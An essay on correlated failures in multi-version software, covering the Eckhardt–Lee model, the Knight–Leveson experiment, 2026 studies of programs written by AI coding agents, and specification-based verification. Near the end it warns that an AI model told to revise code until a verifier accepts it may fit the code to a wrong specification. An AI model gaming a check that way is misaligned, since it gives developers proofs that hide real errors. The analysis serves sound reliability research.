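Knight and Leveson were judging their own document, but their two examples support their judgment. Anyone who knows what a straight line is should see that three points can lie on one whichever point is in the middle. The programmers who forgot this understood the question but did not consider every case. Programmers can therefore make the same mistake even when the requirement is clear. In practice, many requirements are worse than this one, and Bishop names the requirement as the major cause of similar faults in most of the early experiments.

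### The Eckhardt–Lee model

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) give a model of coincident failures that applies to any of these causes. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input *x*, the difficulty function θ(*x*) is the proportion of those programmers whose version would fail on *x*. If θ(*x*) = 0.05, one programmer in twenty would write a version that fails on that input. Any particular version either fails on *x* or does not, so θ(*x*) is a probability only because the developer does not know in advance whose version they will get.

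Now suppose that the developer picks two versions from this population at random, and that the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. On a given input *x*, each version fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The chance that both fail on an input from actual use is the average of θ(*x*)² over all inputs, with more weight for inputs that occur more often. Writing E for this average gives

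P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the failure probability of an average version, so (E[θ])² is the probability that two versions would both fail on an input if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the versions fail independently if and only if θ is constant, ignoring inputs that have zero probability.

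When some inputs are harder than others, even programmers who have never met will write versions whose failures are correlated. Keeping teams apart can stop one team from passing its mistakes to another, but it does not make the hard inputs easier.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.05, and that the other 99% are easy, with θ = 0.0002. An average version then fails with probability

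E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0002 = 0.000698,

which is close to the average of 0.0007 in the Knight–Leveson experiment. If two versions failed independently, they would both fail on 0.49 inputs in a million. The model gives

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0002² ≈ 0.000025,

or 25 inputs in a million, about 51 times as many.

The reason is that an input is more likely to be hard if one version has failed on it. Only 1% of all inputs are hard, but hard inputs make up 0.0005/0.000698, or about 72%, of those that version A gets wrong. Version B therefore fails on 3.6% of the inputs that A gets wrong, compared with 0.07% of all inputs.

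Applying the same formula in reverse to the 1986 results shows how much θ varied in that experiment. The average pair of versions failed together on 13 inputs in a million, and the average failure probability was 0.0007. This implies that θ had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.0035, or five times its average, compared with seven times in the example. Very uneven difficulty is therefore enough by itself to produce as many coincident failures as Knight and Leveson saw.

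Dependence between versions is separate from their quality. If θ were 0.3 for every input, two versions would fail together on 9% of inputs, which is very poor, but their failures would be independent. Two excellent versions can be strongly dependent if their few failures are all on the same kind of input.

### More versions and more testing

On an input with difficulty θ, a vote among three versions fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, and the overall failure rate is the average of this probability over all inputs. In the example, the vote fails on 73 inputs in a million, compared with 698 for a single version. Voting therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of about ten, whereas the factor would be almost 500 if the versions failed independently.

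Knight and Leveson suggested that a developer might reach the required reliability by using more versions and predicting the result with this model. In the example, five versions would reduce the failures to about 12 in a million. But adding versions helps only on inputs that most programmers get right. Where θ is above 0.5, a vote fails more often than a single version, and adding versions increases the failure rate further.

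The web shop's voucher rule shows how this can happen. Suppose that six out of ten programmers think the 10-euro voucher does not reduce what the customer has spent. On orders where this misreading changes the postage, a single version has a 60% chance of being wrong. The chance rises to 65% for a majority vote among three versions and 75% for a vote among eleven. Because most programmers misread the rule, adding versions pushes the failure rate on these orders towards 100%.

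Testing does not necessarily make versions more independent either. Suppose that the programmers in the earlier example test their versions until no failures remain on the easy inputs, but learn nothing about the hard ones. A single version now fails on 500 inputs in a million instead of 698. Two versions still fail together on 25 in a million, which is now 100 times the independent value. (The factor of 100 is one divided by the share of inputs that are hard. This is Bishop's formula for masking again, since an OR that hides mistakes on most inputs also brings θ down to zero on them.)

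If the programmers instead made the hard inputs ten times less difficult and left the others alone, a single version would fail on 248 inputs in a million, and two versions would fail together on only 0.3 in a million, making coincident failures more than 80 times rarer. Finding the inputs that many people get wrong is therefore much more useful than removing the same number of failures elsewhere.

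Knight and Leveson recommended that software developers do as hardware designers do, which is to look for ways in which several parts could fail together and then change the design, rather than rely on chance to make designs different. They gave the example of an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Finding such common causes is harder in software because developers first need to know which inputs are difficult, and they may overlook the same ones as the other programmers. Bishop describes as promising some attempts to predict where the difficulties will be from measurements of the program's functions.

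The model is more useful for explaining why versions have failed together than for predicting how often the versions in a new system will. It gives an average over all the pairs that the population could produce, and the pair a developer gets may be much better or worse. The developer also rarely knows θ. Eckhardt and Lee had little evidence for estimating it, so they tried different assumptions. Even 27 versions are too few to tell whether one programmer in a hundred would fail on a given input or one in ten thousand.

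### Two methods with different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both authors. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and D. Miller refined the model in *Conceptual modelling of coincident failures in multi-version software*. As Bishop explains, they let an input's difficulty depend on how a team develops its program. If two teams use different methods, an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

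Let θ_A(*x*) be the chance that a version written with method A fails on input *x*, and θ_B(*x*) the same chance for method B. If the developer picks one version of each kind independently, both fail on *x* with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance in the last term is positive if inputs that are harder than average for one method tend to be harder than average for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions written with different methods can fail together less often than independent versions would.

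Return to the example and suppose that method B also has 1% of hard inputs, with the same difficulties as before, but that none of them are hard for method A. On 2% of inputs, one method has θ = 0.05 and the other has θ = 0.0002. On the remaining 98%, both have θ = 0.0002. The probability that both versions fail is then

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.0002 + 0.98 × 0.0002² ≈ 0.00000024.

Both versions fail on 0.24 inputs in a million, although each version is exactly as reliable as before. The rate would be 0.49 in a million if they failed independently, and it is 25 in a million for two versions written with the same method.

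Most of this advantage disappears if even a small part of the hard inputs overlap, as the same calculation shows:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail, per million inputs | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 51 times |
| 50% | 12.6 | 26 times |
| 10% | 2.7 | 5.6 times |
| 1% | 0.49 | Equal |
| 0% | 0.24 | Half |

If only a tenth of the hard inputs remain hard for both methods, the versions still fail together more than five times as often as independent versions would. This is much better than using the same method twice, but multiplying the two failure rates would still greatly underestimate how often both fail. The multiplication is justified in this example only if the second method makes 99% of the first method's hard inputs easy.

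Telling teams to use different tools may not make their programs fail on different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish between letting teams choose their own methods, in the hope that these will differ, and requiring them to use different ones. Bishop found that the choice of programming language had little to do with how many faults versions shared. A programmer can forget that an angle can be 180 degrees in any language, for example. Bishop also found that programmers seemed to make fewer faults overall in strictly structured languages such as Ada.

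A different algorithm is more promising. Three points lie on a straight line exactly when the triangle between them has zero area. A programmer who calculates the area instead of an angle does not need to know which point is in the middle, so there is no second case to forget. However, points that are very nearly on a line may still cause rounding problems in both programs.

There is some evidence that failures can be negatively correlated. In the follow-up to the reactor project, Bishop and his colleagues found pairs of faults that made programs fail together much less often than they would have if their failures were independent. The faults were in similar functions that returned either 0 or 1. When one program was wrong it always returned 1, and when the other was wrong it always returned 0. They never failed together, because the first could be wrong only when the correct answer was 0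 and the second only when it was 1. But this depended on the particular mistakes the programmers happened to make, which a developer could hardly arrange in advance.

Even so, using two methods is a reasonable choice for a developer who cannot tell which is better. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, and expanding the square shows that

E[θ_Aθ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2.

If one version is written with method A and the other with method B, the two therefore fail together no more often than the average for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. They may still fail together more often than two versions written with A if B is much less reliable, because B's extra failures can outweigh the benefit of different inputs being hard for each method.

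None of this helps much if both teams misunderstand the requirement in the same way. If most programmers misread the voucher rule, θ_A and θ_B are both high on the affected orders, whatever algorithms the teams use. Some experimenters therefore gave their teams different specifications as well. Bishop reports that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by incomplete or ambiguous descriptions, but he is less convinced that using several specifications is worthwhile, because they might not describe the same program. He expects developers in practice to use one good specification unless they can prove mathematically that the alternatives are equivalent.

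## The experiment repeated with programs written by AI

AI models have made it cheap to produce several versions of a program, and a developer can now get a version by a different author by switching to another company's model. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested whether programs written this way fail independently, and both found that they do not. One still recommends N-version programming with AI, while the other concludes that current models do not meet the method's requirements.

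### The 1986 requirement given to coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it create files, run its own programs and correct them. The researchers used 23 models and five kinds of this software, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked each model for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, which made 69 attempts. Like the students, the agents received the requirement, fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs and the function for comparing real numbers. A short instruction described what to deliver but suggested no algorithm.

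Forty-eight programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Of the other 21 attempts, twelve produced no program, five produced a program that crashed immediately, and only four failed because of a wrong output. Shape of Code points out that the agents got no chance to repair a rejected program.

Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on one million random inputs and compared all 241 output values with those of a new reference program. Twenty-seven programs never failed. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs. A program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests only about one time in eight, so it was lucky to reach this stage. The programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, compared with about 700 for the students' programs.

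The 1986 and 2026 programs were tested on different inputs, so these averages do not show that the agents were better programmers. In 1986 the coordinates of the radar points lay between −40 and 40, rounded to the nearest 0.1, and Knight notes that they were not uniformly distributed. In 2026 they were uniformly distributed between −100 and 100. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes a rerun of four of the AI programs with points that tended to lie closer together. Three of them together failed up to 3.9 times as often as before, while the fourth, in Python, failed less often. Some of the 27 programs that never failed might also fail on other kinds of inputs.

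Ron and colleagues tested for independence with Knight and Leveson's formula. It predicted that two or more programs would fail on about 115 inputs, but the observed number was 429. The difference is 29.2 standard deviations, which chance cannot explain. A comparison of individual programs shows that the AI programs were further from independence than the students' programs, even though the observed number was 3.7 times the expected number for the AI programs and ten times for the students'.

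### Sixteen identical failure records

For each pair of programs, Ron and colleagues calculated φ (phi), which measures how far two failure records agree. If program A fails on *f*_A of *n* inputs, program B on *f*_B, and both on *f*_AB, then

φ = (*n f*_AB − *f*_A *f*_B) / √(*f*_A *f*_B (*n* − *f*_A)(*n* − *f*_B)).

φ is 0 if the programs fail together exactly as often as independence predicts, and negative if they do so less often. It is 1 only if they fail on exactly the same inputs. Even strongly dependent programs usually stay well below 1. In the 1986 experiment, one version failed on 323 inputs and another failed on all of those and 613 more, which gives a φ of 0.59.

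φ has no value if one of the programs never fails, so it applies only to the 210 pairs among the 21 programs that did. For 121 of these pairs, φ was exactly 1. In 87 of the 121 the two programs came from different agents, and in 81 they were in different languages.

Among 21 programs, there can be 121 pairs with identical failure records only if 16 programs share one record, which gives 120 pairs, and two others share another. The counts for each language show that the group of 16 consists of eight Rust, four Python and four Pascal programs. The remaining figures fit exactly if these 16 all failed on the same 419 inputs, two more programs failed on those inputs and on others, and the group of two accounts for the last 10 coincident failures. So 18 of the 48 programs failed on each of the 419 inputs, whereas in the 1986 experiment no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail.

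The total of 429 doesn't show this because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or 18. The expected number, 115, is also misleadingly high because most of it comes from the one very bad program, which would often fail together with others by chance. Without that program, independence predicts about 31 coincident failures, and there would still be 429.

The rate at which an average pair of programs fails together is more informative. Pairs of AI programs failed together on an average of 57 inputs in a million, compared with 0.1 expected if failures were independent. Pairs of student programs failed together on an average of 13 in a million, compared with an expected 0.4. Two AI programs were therefore more likely to fail together than two student programs, even though each AI program was less likely to fail.

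Using several languages did not prevent this. Within each language there were 419 coincident failures, the same inputs each time. (Shape of Code recalculated these numbers from the published data and got between 424 and 426, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

### The wrong circle and the ambiguous angle

Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two of the fifteen launch conditions, both of which depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program needs to calculate the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the faulty programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

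If all three angles of a triangle are acute, its smallest enclosing circle is its circumcircle. If one angle is obtuse, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost on a line. A circle of radius 5 encloses them, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

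Another of the fifteen conditions concerns a circle around three consecutive points. A program that calculates the wrong circle would be expected to fail there too, but none of the Rust programs did, which does not fit this diagnosis well. Perhaps they handled that condition differently, or the random inputs rarely exposed the fault, but Ron and colleagues do not explain it.

The second fault involves two conditions that test whether three points form an angle that differs from 180 degrees by more than some margin. With a margin of 10 degrees, the angle must be less than 170 or more than 190. Any corner can be measured from either side, for example as 169 degrees or 191, and in exact arithmetic the choice does not affect the result. But the comparison function treats two numbers as equal if their difference is small relative to their size. Suppose it ignores differences of up to a millionth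 of their size. An angle 0.00018 degrees below 170 then counts as less than 170, because a millionth of 170 is only 0.00017. Measured from the other side, the same corner is 0.00018 degrees above 190, which counts as equal to 190 because a millionth of 190 is 0.00019.

The requirement does not specify which side to measure. The reference program used one side, and programs written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other. The Gemini programs are almost certainly the two that shared 10 failures.

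ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) had criticised the requirement for this kind of problem long before. It describes the research company's attempt to prove that students' programs for the same task were correct. ORA found the requirement weak wherever points nearly coincide or a measurement is very close to its limit, because rounding can then lead two correct programs to opposite answers. It therefore doubted that all the versions Knight and Leveson had classed as faulty really were, and suggested rewriting such conditions to allow either answer in a borderline case. By that rule the Gemini programs may have made no mistake, but the circumcircle programs would still be wrong, because the difference between a radius of 13 and one of 5 is too large to be a borderline case.

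In their summary of results, Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the requirement, and their abstract stresses the parts that are hard or ambiguous. Their figures support difficulty as an explanation, but not ambiguity. The angle comparison explains about 10 of the 429 coincident failures. The rest come from conditions whose meaning is clear to anyone who knows what it means for points to fit inside a circle. Rewriting the requirement, for example to warn about obtuse triangles, might still have helped, but only by telling the programmers how to do the geometry.

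The students' shared faults were similar. Their incomplete test for three points on a line, like the circumcircle, works for some arrangements of the points but not others, and their cosine fault also involved angles near 180 degrees and the comparison function. Knight and Leveson had expected people to make the same mistakes on such special cases even when working alone, and the agents also made the same mistakes as each other.

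However, the students' shared faults overlapped much less than the AI programs' did. Two or more of the four student versions with the cosine fault failed together on only eight inputs, whereas sixteen AI programs, in three languages, failed on exactly the same inputs. A mistake in the reference program probably doesn't explain these identical failures, since 27 programs agreed with it on every input.

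### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 combinations of three programs and counted a combination as wrong whenever at least two of its programs were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

A threefold reduction is small compared with the 19-fold reduction in the Knight–Leveson experiment, where a vote among three student versions failed on average on 37 inputs in a million. A single AI program was more reliable than a single student version, but a vote among three AI programs was less reliable than a vote among three student versions. The two experiments used different inputs, so these comparisons are inexact.

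Much of the gain also comes from outvoting one bad program, which accounts for 56% of all the failures. If one leaves it out, as Littlewood and colleagues did with the worst version from 1986, the average single program fails 173 times and the average vote 123 times, a reduction by a factor of 1.4. The corresponding factor for the students' programs was 11.

Another headline figure in the paper is the 11,844 combinations, or 68%, that never failed. Of these, 10,296 could not lose a vote because they contained at least two of the 27 flawless programs. The other 7,000 combinations tested could have failed, and diversity between faulty programs prevented failure in only 1,548 of them, where the faulty members failed on different inputs.

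The 10,296 triples are still useful to a developer who doesn't know which programs are flawless. Picking one program at random gives a 56% chance of a flawless one, while picking three gives a 68% chance of a vote that never fails. This is Bishop's argument for voting among programs that are probably correct already. But if the vote does fail, it nearly always fails on the same 419 inputs as a typical faulty program, so the other two programs have not helped.

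The benefit of voting depends on the proportion of programs that are wrong on those inputs. Here it was 18 out of 48, or 38%. Because this is below one half, larger votes help, and a vote among all 48 programs would never have failed. This is an advantage of cheap programs, since nobody could have afforded 48 teams of human programmers for a component of this size. Among the Rust programs, however, eight out of 17 had the fault. A single Rust program has a 47% probability of being wrong on the 419 inputs, and a vote among three has a 45% probability. Adding two more faulty programs would have put the Rust group above one half, where voting makes failure more likely.

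The developer could also have looked for an AI system that writes more reliable programs. All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance test ran without failure on a million inputs, so any one of them would have done as well as the best possible vote. But the developer would have known this only after running the programs on all those inputs, and 11 programs for one task are not much evidence about other tasks.

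### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single task cannot show whether the circle fault is typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming contest problems, each with a short statement and one correct output for every input. The researchers started with 1,651 problems and removed those that were too easy, too hard or too short, and a few with several valid answers.

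Twelve models wrote programs in five languages from three kinds of prompt. One prompt only stated the task, one asked the model to reason step by step, and one asked for an unconventional solution. Each combination was sampled five times, giving 900 programs per problem and about 200,000 in total. Unlike the agents in the other study, the models worked from the prompt alone. Nogueira and colleagues discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, which removed 41% of them. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

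To measure dependence, they compared two programs at a time. Suppose there are *T* tests, and program *i* fails *F_i* of them and program *j* fails *F_j*. If the failures fall on tests at random, the expected number of shared failures is

*E* = *F_i F_j* / *T*,

and its variance is

*V* = *F_i F_j* (*T* − *F_i*)(*T* − *F_j*) / (*T*²(*T* − 1)).

If *O* is the observed number of shared failures, then

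*Z* = (*O* − *E*) / √*V*.

For example, two programs that each fail two of ten tests should share 0.4 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.53. *Z* is 3 if they fail the same two tests, 1.1 if they share one failed test, and −0.75 if they share none.

*Z* equals φ multiplied by √(*T* − 1), so the same degree of agreement gives a larger *Z* when there are more tests. Because *Z* cannot exceed 3 with ten tests, the values here are not comparable with the 29.2 from a million inputs.

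The average *Z* on ordinary tests was 2.04, and about two thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. On edge cases the average rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues take this as a sign that failures become more alike under difficult conditions. They are probably right, but part of the increase comes from the larger number of edge cases, because *Z* grows with the number of tests even when φ stays the same. The average of 2.04 corresponds to a φ of about 0.68 if all ten ordinary tests entered the calculation, and 3.39 corresponds to roughly 0.77 with about 20 edge cases per problem.

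Like Knight and Leveson's test, this one assumes that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts a positive *Z* whenever some tests are harder than others, even for authors with nothing in common. A high average therefore does not show that AI models are alike. Comparing pairs of programs from the same AI model with pairs from different ones is more revealing. *Z* was 0.36 higher for same-model pairs on ordinary tests and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Prompts made almost no difference (0.03 on ordinary tests).

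Some pairs of models were much less alike than others. On ordinary tests, the average *Z* was 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.40 for two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2. Stronger models tended to be less like the others, partly because they avoided the simple mistakes that many weak models made.

The text of the programs followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means identical code, two C++ programs for the same problem scored 0.76 on average if they came from the same model and 0.55 if they came from different models. Using the same prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 or 0.03, so asking a model to be unconventional evidently does little to make its code different.

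### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

Nogueira and colleagues also simulated votes among three and five programs. They counted a vote as correct only if the majority passed every test for the problem. To separate the benefit of diversity from the quality of the programs, they introduced a measure called redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain possible under independence that voting actually delivers:

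effectiveness = (*R*_vote − *R*_single) / (*R*_indep − *R*_single).

Here *R*_single is the average proportion of single programs that are correct, *R*_vote is the proportion of votes that are correct, and *R*_indep is the proportion that would be correct if the programs failed independently. *R*_indep equals the probability that a majority passes one test, raised to the power *T*, the number of tests.

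Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. None is fully correct, so *R*_single is 0. If failures were independent, at least two of the three would pass a given test with probability 0.972, and the vote would pass all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. The vote is in fact correct only if all three programs fail different tests. Averaged over many such groups, an effectiveness of 1 would mean that the vote is correct 75% of the time, and 0.4 would mean 30%.

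For three programs picked from the whole collection, the effectiveness was 0.43, and for five it was 0.44. The proportion of correct results rose only from 88% for single programs to 90% for three and 91% for five. (The 88% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other counts, which imply that about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. The voting analysis may have left out the edge cases or weighted the problems differently.)

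The benefit depended mainly on whether the programs came from different models:

| What the programs share or vary | Three programs, same | Three programs, different | Five programs, same | Five programs, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

"Different" means only that at least two programs in the group differ in that property. Most groups picked at random meet this condition for all three properties, so the "different" columns are all close to the overall average and are less useful than the drop in effectiveness when programs share a property. Effectiveness falls a lot when the programs share a model, somewhat when they share a language and hardly at all when they share a prompt. For all twelve models, voting with programs from other models helped more than voting with additional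 programs from the same model.

Even so, no combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS alone was correct 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the most reliable mixture, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini. Adding a weaker model brings different mistakes but also more of them, and here the increase in mistakes mattered more. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures were least alike, had the highest effectiveness, at 0.59 for three programs.

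To find the causes, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs for fifteen of the problems. In one problem, a program had to decide from a grid which values were connected. Thirty-four faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault: they relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of where the values lay. In other problems, many programs used a method too slow to finish in time on the same large inputs. Four of the twelve models wrote 209 of the 254 such programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

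A vote fails when several programs are wrong on the same input, whatever the cause. Programs that share one fault but have 16 different failure patterns can still outvote each other's mistakes on many inputs, as with the students' cosine fault. Nogueira and colleagues' warning that varied failure patterns can give an illusion of diversity is therefore slightly overstated for voting. It is more relevant to a developer who wants to learn from disagreements between programs, because 16 kinds of disagreement may all come from one misunderstanding.

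### Solutions the models may have seen

AI models learn from large amounts of public code, so programs written by different companies' models may draw on the same code. This risk is especially high for the launch interceptor task, because KTH, the Stockholm university where Ron and Monperrus work, has used it as a student exercise for years. *Assignment #1* (2021) sets it for a software engineering course, and *Assignment #1* (2022) requires each group to put its code and tests on GitHub, Bitbucket or the university's own GitHub server.

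Some of these solutions are public. One is daDevBoat's *Decide*, a complete Java program by five students, with tests for each of the fifteen conditions. It implements Knight and Leveson's requirement, as adapted in 2016 by John Regehr and Monperrus himself. It needs a recent version of Java, so it may be too new to have been in the training data of the models in the study, but there were earlier classes of students.

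Many of the models had therefore plausibly seen solutions to the task, though there is no direct evidence that they had. Correct solutions in the training data would make the programs look more reliable than they would be on a new task. Solutions in the training data with the circumcircle fault could help explain why 16 programs had the same failure record. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the factors that may link the programs, but report no search for copied code. The students in 1986 were free to share textbooks, but a textbook is a much weaker common influence than a finished program for the same requirement.

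The contest problems date from 2021, so models may have seen those as well. Nogueira and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains their results. They argue that if it did, the strongest models should have had the most similar failures, but their failures were the least similar. They also argue that memorised solutions would be correct and so would not count as failures. However, public code also contains wrong solutions. The first argument is better, but the weaker models could still have learned the same mistakes from the same sources.

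### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Both studies reject independence, and both found some benefit from voting. Their verdicts differ because they examined different kinds of programs and compared the vote with different alternatives:

| | Ron and colleagues | Nogueira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One program with fifteen conditions | 224 contest problems |
| Authors | Agents that can run and correct their code | Models working from a prompt alone |
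| Admission | 200 random inputs | Three basic tests |
| Inputs for comparison | 1,000,000 | About 30 per problem |
| Result of a three-way vote | Failures fall from 387 to 131 in a million | Correct results rise from 88% to 90% |
| Standard of comparison | The average single program | Independent failures and the best single model |

How much voting helps depends on the task. In the launch interceptor study, one fault dominated and more than half of the programs were flawless, so a vote often included two correct programs. In the contest study, the researchers had removed the problems that most programs solved, leaving ones on which models often make mistakes.

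The admission test also affects which faults remain. Programs that pass 200 random tests are likely to have only faults that rarely cause failures. Most of the circle programs still passed, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing all 200 tests. Three basic tests remove far fewer faults, and programs that pass them can still fail on a large share of inputs.

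The two groups' findings would sound more alike if both judged voting by how much it reduces failures. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, voting among three programs cuts the proportion of wrong results from 12% to 10%, or by a factor of 1.2. The factor for Ron and colleagues is 3, or 1.4 without the worst program.

Redundancy effectiveness can also be calculated for the launch interceptor programs by counting failures per input. If the programs had failed independently, a vote among three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million, so almost all of the 387 failures would have disappeared. Voting actually removed 256, or 66%. Without the worst program, it removed 29% of the possible amount, compared with 43% in the contest study. One vendor's programs never failed, so no vote could have beaten the best single author in either study.

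Ron and colleagues' recommendation therefore holds for a developer who would otherwise pick one AI program at random, but not for one who can find out which model is best at the task. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test the strongest single model before paying for several, and the launch interceptor results support this advice. For developers who do use several programs, both studies suggest mixing models, but neither justifies multiplying the programs' failure rates to estimate how often they fail together. In the launch interceptor study, when both programs in a pair were faulty, their failure records were identical 55% of the time if they came from different agents and 65% of the time if they came from the same agent.

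Neither study covers the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The most recent ones tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in the launch interceptor experiment. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of cost. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either study in full. Shape of Code's rerun with different inputs used existing programs and did not measure coincident failures.

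Repeating the launch interceptor experiment with stronger models may reveal little, because programs that never fail cannot show whether failures are independent. Ron and colleagues also produced only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so they could not tell whether a model that chose the wrong circle once would do so every time.

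## How a specification check lets a shared error through

A developer can replace several programs and a vote with one program and one specification. Two authors write these independently, working from the same requirement. A verifier then accepts or rejects the program, but it has no access to the requirement, so it can establish only that the program and the specification agree.

Voters and verifiers handle disagreement differently. If one of three versions is wrong, the voter passes on the majority output and the system keeps running. A verifier compares only two texts and rejects the code if they conflict. As with a comparison of two versions, the conflict doesn't show which author made the mistake. Stopping does little harm when the code is not yet in service, because somebody can check the requirement to find out who was wrong.

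As with pairs of programs, stopping on disagreement lets fewer errors through than voting does. Bishop calculates that a pair of versions that stops on disagreement is safe with 99% probability if each version has a 90% chance of containing no fault. This figure is too optimistic for code and a specification, because it assumes that their authors make mistakes independently and ignores specifications that contain no mistakes but permit too much.

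A verifier can also reject code when both the code and the specification are correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a programming contest. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous rhombus. The program correctly calculated the number of cells as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. An AI model wrote a specification that followed the wording of the problem, with one cell for order 1 and 4(*n* − 1) more cells at each later order *n*. Both definitions give 1, 5, 13 and so on, but proving that they always agree requires a proof by induction, which the proof tool could not find by itself. A rejection is therefore a reason to look for a mistake, but it does not prove that there is one.

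In a recovery block, a scheme that grew out of research at Newcastle upon Tyne in the 1970s, a separately written acceptance test checks each output of the main program. If the output fails the test, the computer returns to an earlier state and runs a spare program. Simcox says that the test was originally meant to check whether a result was acceptable, without guaranteeing that it was correct. He recommends making the test short and simple, because the whole scheme depends on it. A short specification also leaves less room for mistakes of its own, but it tends to accept more wrong code.

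### What can happen to wrong code

Suppose that the web shop's programmer has misread the voucher rule, so that the customer with the 55-euro order and the 10-euro voucher gets free postage instead of paying 5 euros. What happens next depends on what the specification requires for this order:

| Postage under the specification | Verdict on the code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 euros | Rejected | The specification is right |
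| 6 euros | Rejected | The specification is wrong in a different way |
| 0 or 5 euros | Accepted | The specification is weak |
| 0 euros | Accepted | Both authors made the same error |

Only the last case can result from correlated mistakes by the two authors. The weak specification would accept this mistake from any programmer, even one who thinks nothing like whoever wrote the specification.

Wang and colleagues sort specifications for wrong code into nearly the same classes, which they call correct, wrong, weak and misled. A misled specification passes because it describes what the faulty code does. The AI models in their study could see the code when they wrote the specification, so they may have followed it. Two authors who see only the requirement can misread it in the same way without any copying.

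To find out why wrong code passed, one can take an input on which the code fails and check whether the specification also allows the correct output. A weak specification allows it, but one with the shared error forbids it, so if another programmer later corrects the postage to 5 euros, the verifier will reject the correction.

When a verifier rejects wrong code because it doesn't match a wrong specification, somebody who rereads the requirement may find both mistakes. But if the developer tells an AI model to revise the code until the verifier accepts it, the model may make the code match the wrong specification. The code would then charge 6 euros, with a proof that it meets the specification.

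Repair cannot make up for a weak specification. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a specification, wrote code to match it, and then used the verifier's messages to repair the code without changing the specification. For one model's C programs, repair raised the number that verified from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that both verified and had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

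Qian and colleagues test for completeness by comparing the model's specification with a list of conditions that they compiled by hand. The comparison runs in opposite directions for preconditions and postconditions. Let *P* and *Q* be a precondition and a postcondition that express the requirement fully, and *P*′ and *Q*′ the ones that an author actually wrote. The written specification is strong enough if

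*P* ⇒ *P*′ and *Q*′ ⇒ *Q*.

The first condition means that the specification must cover every input the requirement covers. The second means that it must allow only outputs the requirement allows. The specification "Postage is 0 or 5 euros" violates the second condition. An author can violate the first by excluding awkward inputs. For example, if the precondition allows only orders without a voucher, the proof does not cover the orders that the code gets wrong, and the verifier accepts the code.

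### How much wrong code gets through

Let *q* be the share of programs that are wrong before the check, and *e* the escape rate, the share of wrong programs that the specification accepts. Assume for now that the verifier accepts all correct code. Then a share 1 − *q* of all programs is correct and accepted, and a share *qe* is wrong and accepted. The wrong share of accepted code is

*qe* / (1 − *q* + *qe*).

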